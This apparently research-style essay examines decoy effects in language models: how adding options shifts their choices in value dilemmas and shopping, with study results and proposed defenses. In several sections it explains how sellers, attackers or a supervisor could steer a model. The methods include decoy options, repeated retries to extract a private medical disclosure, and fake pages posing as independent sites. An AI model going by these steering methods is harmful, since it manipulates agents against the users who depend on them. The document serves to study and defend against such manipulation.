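*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) makes the second possibility plausible. In the study, seven open models chose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes, and people whom a driverless car could sacrifice. One model, gpt-oss-20b, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every test, a single ranking with random errors couldn't explain the number and size of such inconsistencies.

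In most cases, a mixture of several rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking, and the gains were largest for isotopes and the driverless car. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The extra rankings don't necessarily represent competing values, because some models also had several rankings for the sizes of American cities, where only one ranking is correct.

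Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture idea on moral principles, and a mixture fit only 13 of their 60 sets of choices. They required the probabilities to fit exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues asked which explanation predicted better, so both results can be right. Mixtures may be a useful approximation even if they don't accurately describe how models choose.

A mixture of fixed rankings can violate IIA. Suppose half of a model's runs rank withholding first. Another 30% rank disclosing first, then the phone call, then withholding, and 20% rank the phone call first, then disclosing, then withholding. When the only actions are disclosing and withholding, each gets 50%. Adding the phone call leaves withholding at 50% but lowers disclosing to 30%, which shifts the log-odds of disclosing relative to withholding by −0.51.

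But a fixed mixture can't violate regularity, for the same reason that Natenzon's random errors can't. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) makes this point about random utility models in general, which include these mixtures. The best evidence of a decoy effect is therefore a rise in the target's own share, such as from 50% on the two-action list to 60% with the decoy. Such a rise would show that the list had changed either a ranking or how often the model uses each one.

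### What follows for value rankings

An Elo calculation produces a ranking from any set of choices, even circular ones. If a model put truthfulness above privacy, privacy above care and care above truthfulness, Elo would still give each value a rating. Before adding a third action, researchers therefore need evidence that the choices behind the ranking are consistent.

In November 2026, Wasson and colleagues reported such a test for seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care. They presented violations of the principles in all 21 pairs and, with reasoning turned off, read the probability of each answer from each model's first token. Of the 36 sets of choices that loosely fit a single ranking, only eight followed that ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the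 worst of the seven, but it ranked them sixth worst when the two violations in each pair swapped places.

Even a model that passed this test perfectly could change its odds when a third action was added. The proposed experiment would show how much such changes could affect a published ranking. Multiplying a log-odds shift by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points, so a rise from 50% to 60% in the probability of choosing a value equals 70 points. A decoy that had this effect in every dilemma between privacy and truthfulness could reverse their order if they were less than 70 points apart.

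Survey questions about values can have the same weakness. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example in which a model rates how important family is in life. With "not at all important" among the answers, the model gave 84% probability to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without "not at all important", which had received little probability, the figures were 75% and 15%, so the odds of "very important" over "not very important" fell from 12:1 to 5:1. Removing the lowest answer also makes "not very important" the new lowest, which may change its meaning.

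Comparisons between models may be more stable than any one model's scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models two-option questions about cultural values, varying the role, topic, language and temperature. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, even though their scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. The study didn't add a third option, and a decoy that affected some models more than others could change the ranking.

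Anyone who publishes a value ranking built from two-action dilemmas should say that it describes choices between two actions, and report enough for readers to judge how far it extends:

- The share of answers for each action and for refusals, in each order.
- The fraction of dilemmas in which the model was locked to a position, next to the fraction expected by chance.
- The model version, the way the researcher accessed it and whether reasoning was on.
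- The number of dilemmas, separately from the number of answers, and how many dilemmas the researcher discarded because the choice wasn't close.
- The ranking recalculated from lists of three actions.

The last calculation should use only answers in which the model chose one of the two original actions. Otherwise, the added action's labels alone could change the order of the values.

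## Steering a model by choosing its options

Dana's supervisor could add the group message to the model's list of actions, hoping that disclosing her seizure will look moderate beside it. The effect depends on how likely the model already is to disclose. Suppose the decoy multiplies the odds of disclosing over withholding by 1.5, enough to turn an even choice into 60/40, and the model never picks the decoy itself. A 20% chance of disclosing would then rise to 27%, and a 5% chance to about 7%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the decoy changes that answer only when the probability of disclosing was already between 40% and 50%.

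### Who can add an option

Sellers are in the best position to steer a model by choosing its options. A seller can list a worse version of its own product at the same price, and rivals' prices and ratings are public. It can also run the same model thousands of times to learn which attributes most affect the model's choices. The choice doesn't have to be close, because small gains add up. Raising a product's share from 5% to 7.3% would add about 2,300 sales per 100,000 shoppers. But what a seller learns can go out of date. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row of a results page before an update and the top row after it.

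Job applicants are in a much weaker position. An applicant could submit a second, worse résumé under a false name, but without knowing the rivals' qualifications, they can't tell whether it would also be worse than the rivals' résumés. The applicant also has only one decision to influence, so the decoy helps little unless the model is nearly undecided between the applicant and a rival. A recruitment agency could do this more easily by sending a weaker candidate alongside its favorite.

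A user can write the whole list of options and try again if the model refuses. The supervisor needs only one disclosure, and has to know only that the model sometimes discloses. If the model has a 5% chance of disclosing each time without a decoy, ten new conversations give a 40% chance of at least one disclosure. Adding the decoy raises that to 53%, so retrying matters more than the decoy.

A search company chooses which results an agent reads and, like a seller, can profit from small shifts across many decisions. Outsiders can influence the results too. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes an attack in which several pages, posing as independent news sites, institutions and forums, all support the same claim. This attack relies on false agreement, but an attacker could also create a decoy by publishing a page about a worse product. For the decoy to work, the attacker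 would need to know which products the agent is comparing, and the agent would have to be close to undecided between them.

Other agents may be best able to predict a model's preferences. An agent drafting options for another agent that runs on the same model can estimate the other's choice by answering the question itself first. Options can also change without anyone intending to steer the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that adding a tool to an agent's catalog can change how a decision model chooses among the existing tools.

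### Prices, ranks and labels in shopping experiments

No experiment on shopping agents published by early December 2026 appears to add a product that only one of two competitors dominates. The closest experiments change a product's price, rank or label instead.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* tested 17 models in a simulated web store. Each model had two products open in browser tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. The researchers inserted a message under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the messages added to a model's chance of choosing the product they favored.

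| Model | Products as listed | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 34 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The last two columns use the same pairs of products. For GPT-5, the effect of the messages more than doubled once the prices were equal, because little else separated the products. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the first product almost every time, so the messages hardly affected it.

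The researchers conclude that models are more easily swayed than people. The messages shifted the choices of thirty people, who were given the original pairs, by 10 points, close to GPT-5's 13. The gap was larger for ratings. A higher rating added 30 to 80 points for most models but only 5 for people. But preferring a better-rated product isn't a bias unless the user wants something else.

Most models seemed to choose the higher-rated product, and to choose by price when ratings were equal. Larger gaps in price or rating had little further effect. Decoys wouldn't affect a model that followed this rule strictly, because adding a worse product can't change which of the others has the higher rating.

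Allouah and colleagues built ACES, a mock store that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their labels, prices and ratings. The table gives the effect of each change on the log-odds of choosing a product over any other. The figures for ratings and prices are calculated from their estimates.

| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
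|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Price 10% lower | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

A decoy that turned an even choice into 60/40 would add 0.41 to the log-odds, the same effect as a price cut of 17% to 22%. The store's "Overall Pick" label had a larger effect on all three models. Real decoys may be weaker than this hypothetical one. In 3.6 million wine purchases from British grocery stores, Devine found that dominated wines changed preferences by only about 1%.

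The ACES estimates couldn't reveal a decoy effect even if there was one, because they come from a conditional logit. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) explains that this statistical model, like Luce's rule, assumes IIA.

In another ACES test, eight products were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating, so it dominated the other seven. When the difference was 0.1, GPT-4o failed to choose the better product 72% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 15% for GPT-4.1. A model that misses such a difference between a target and its decoy has no reason to favor the target, so a seller would need a decoy that is clearly worse.

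Influences that produce similar choice shares can also differ widely in strength. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) reports 113,472 trials in which seven models, including GPT-4o, chose between matched headphones or coffee machines. The researchers added a sales message to one product and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. In six of the conditions tested, the product with the message won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the message's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. To measure a decoy's effect in the same way, a researcher could raise the target's price until the model was indifferent, once with the decoy and once without, keeping the decoy worse than the target throughout.

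*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a market that includes decoys. Consumer surplus, the quality consumers got minus the price they paid, stayed about the same when only decoys could influence the shopper, but fell 29% when only position could. However, the shopper was a formula in which a decoy added a fixed bonus to the target's score, so the result depends on the effect sizes the simulation assumes and doesn't show how a language model would respond to a worse product.

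In April, Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026, *Agentic Marketing*) registered a trial that will give people and models dominated lotteries, some of them with marketing. The trial will measure whether marketing can get them to choose a bad option. A decoy test would instead measure whether adding a bad option leads them to choose a better one more often.

### Nudges in a game with hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, used a game in which a player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and revealing each number costs points. The published version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), reports that models were far more responsive than people to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, gives figures for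 the 14 models in that version:

- **Default basket:** people accepted it about 88% of the time, and several models 99% to 100%.
- **Early suggestion of a random basket:** people accepted it 35% of the time, and many models much more often.
- **Late suggestion:** people accepted it 25% of the time, but some models only 7% to 13%.
- **Highlighting of less useful information:** people used it 57% of the time, and most models 83% to 100%.

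Accepting the default was often sensible, because it was the basket with the most prizes, ignoring how much each prize was worth. In the 2025 version, the default raised people's average score from 161 points to 175 and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to 180. The models' greater tendency to accept the default therefore isn't always a weakness.

The games with suggestions come closest to testing added options, since they had six baskets instead of five. But the message recommended a basket and revealed its largest number for free, so these games don't test a decoy.

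### When a model advises a person

Models can also influence people. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US a series of decisions designed to trigger biases. One group had no assistant. Another could consult Pip, an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering, and a fourth had to do the same with a version of Pip that asked questions instead of giving answers.

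In the decoy task, half of each group saw the *Economist* offer with its print-only decoy, and the other half saw it without the decoy. The shares below are derived from BIT's regression estimates.

| Group | Chose online only, no decoy | Chose online only, with decoy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| Optional assistant | 83% | 65% | 18 |
| Required assistant | 85% | 55% | 30 |
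| Reflective assistant | 81% | 64% | 17 |

BIT measured the decoy effect by the fall in online-only choices, which also counts people who chose the decoy. In the group without an assistant, the share choosing the print-and-online bundle didn't rise, so the 10-point fall wasn't a decoy effect in the usual sense. If the same share chose the decoy in the group required to use an assistant, the bundle still gained about 20 points there.

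Pip's advice suggests why. Without the decoy, Pip could describe the expensive bundle as a pricing trick, which favored the online subscription. With the decoy present, Pip pointed it out and explained that it pushed people toward the bundle, but still recommended the bundle as "the most logical choice, based on a direct comparison".

When people were required to use the same assistant, it reduced the effects of sunk costs, past outcomes and irrelevant numbers, so its advice didn't make them more biased in general. When BIT removed the assistant and offered gym memberships with a similar decoy, the groups no longer differed significantly.

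BIT also used the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem, without adding options to either. Of people without an assistant, 85% approved of switching the train and 14% approved of pushing the man. Ordinary advice didn't significantly change that gap. With the reflective assistant, the figures were 83% and 27%. BIT suggests this assistant made people notice how similar the cases are. But the regression seems to compare people by which case they saw first, and someone answering a first case had no earlier one to compare it with.

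Dropouts weaken all these results. In the group without an assistant, 94% of people finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use Pip and 65% of those with the reflective version. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could greatly reduce or reverse some of the effects, including those in the decoy and trolley tasks.

A model can also influence people by choosing what to show them. ProMarket, a publication on markets and competition, describes an experiment in which 265 people had 15 euros to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. Those who used a conversational AI spent more than those who used ordinary search, and the effect was largest when the researchers had told the AI to steer people toward expensive items. Including a worse option can also affect how people judge the others. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) cites an experiment by Eickhoff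 in which people rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when they also saw a clearly worse one.

### Honest additions

Adding an option can change the odds without being manipulative. If Dana suggests stating only the restriction, a model that would have disclosed her seizure may choose that instead, which lowers the odds of disclosing over withholding. But Dana wants the model to choose the option she adds, whereas the supervisor who adds the group message is counting on the model to reject it.

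A rough test is whether the person would still add the option if it couldn't affect the choice among the others. A publisher that sells a print-only subscription because some readers want one passes this test, even if that option also makes the bundle look cheap. An applicant who lies by inventing a weaker rival fails it.

But a model usually can't observe these motives. The models that Choi and colleagues tested chose the actions GPT-5 added twice as often as the actions people wrote, so whoever drafts the list might also steer a model using only reasonable options.

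### Defenses and their costs

Nobody appears to have tested these defenses against a decoy in a value dilemma. The table gives the closest evidence and the number of separate questions a model must answer for lists of 3, 8 and 20 options.

| Defense | Questions (3 / 8 / 20 options) | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dominated options first | 1 / 1 / 1, if a program removes them | No direct test, but the model never sees the decoy |
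| Compare every pair in both orders | 6 / 56 / 380 | Nearly eliminated the effect of different worse images |
| Score options separately | 3 / 8 / 20 | Kept Jev's scores stable but cost 8.7 points of accuracy |
| Warn the model | 1 / 1 / 1 | No reliable benefit in hiring |
| Reason for longer | 1 / 1 / 1, with longer answers | No reliable benefit for six other biases |

A program can easily remove dominated products, because it can compare prices and ratings exactly. For Dana's dilemma, a person or another model must first judge which actions are worse, and the ACES results show that models can miss small differences. The removal also has to happen before the choosing model sees the list, since Pip recognized the decoy and recommended the bundle anyway. Removing an option is safe only if the comparison covers everything the user cares about. A washing machine with a higher price and a lower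 rating might be the only one that fits the kitchen.

This defense doesn't stop someone from adding an extreme option or a near-copy, because neither has to be dominated. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* proposes protecting against copies by using a decision model's internal representations to detect similar options. The method guarantees full protection only when the copies' representations are identical.

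Comparing options in pairs keeps the decoy out of the direct comparison between the target and the competitor, but the decoy can still affect the ranking when the results are combined. Suppose a model picks disclosing over withholding half the time, disclosing over the group message (the decoy) 99% of the time, and withholding over the group message 75% of the time. Adding up each option's win rates gives disclosing 1.49 and withholding 1.25, although the model is indifferent between them. Choosing between the top two by their direct comparison avoids this problem.

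The evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias is weak so far. The October 2026 study by Kraishan found no reliable benefit, but it did not test decoys. It tested anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan), availability (relying on what comes easily to mind) and confirmation bias. It collected 12,350 answers, with reasoning limits from zero to 8,192 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning models' average bias was 0.03 higher than that of similar models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

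Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the clearest test of whether the amount of reasoning affects bias. Its average reasoning length rose from zero to about 600 tokens as the limit increased, but its bias stayed about the same. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded their limits. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any question, so the study can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

All seven models also leaned the opposite way from people on loss aversion, though results varied widely across the five questions that measured it. If loss aversion causes the decoy effect in people, these models might show a weaker one.

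Other studies give mixed results. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, reasoning made two Qwen models more sensitive to descriptions of the buyer's situation. Some reasoning models in Cherep's game responded to nudges more like people do, but Dolan reports an estimate that such agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard models.

Telling the model what the user wants may work better than a general warning. Allouah and colleagues found that telling models to ignore position had little effect, while also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less sensitive to the "Overall Pick" label. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, telling models that the user distrusted experts nearly eliminated the effect of the messages. Neither study tested decoys, but a clear priority makes a choice less close, so a decoy is less likely to change it. Dana's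 firm could tell its model that it may share safety restrictions but never diagnoses. The model would then have a firm reason not to disclose her seizure, whether or not the supervisor adds the group message.
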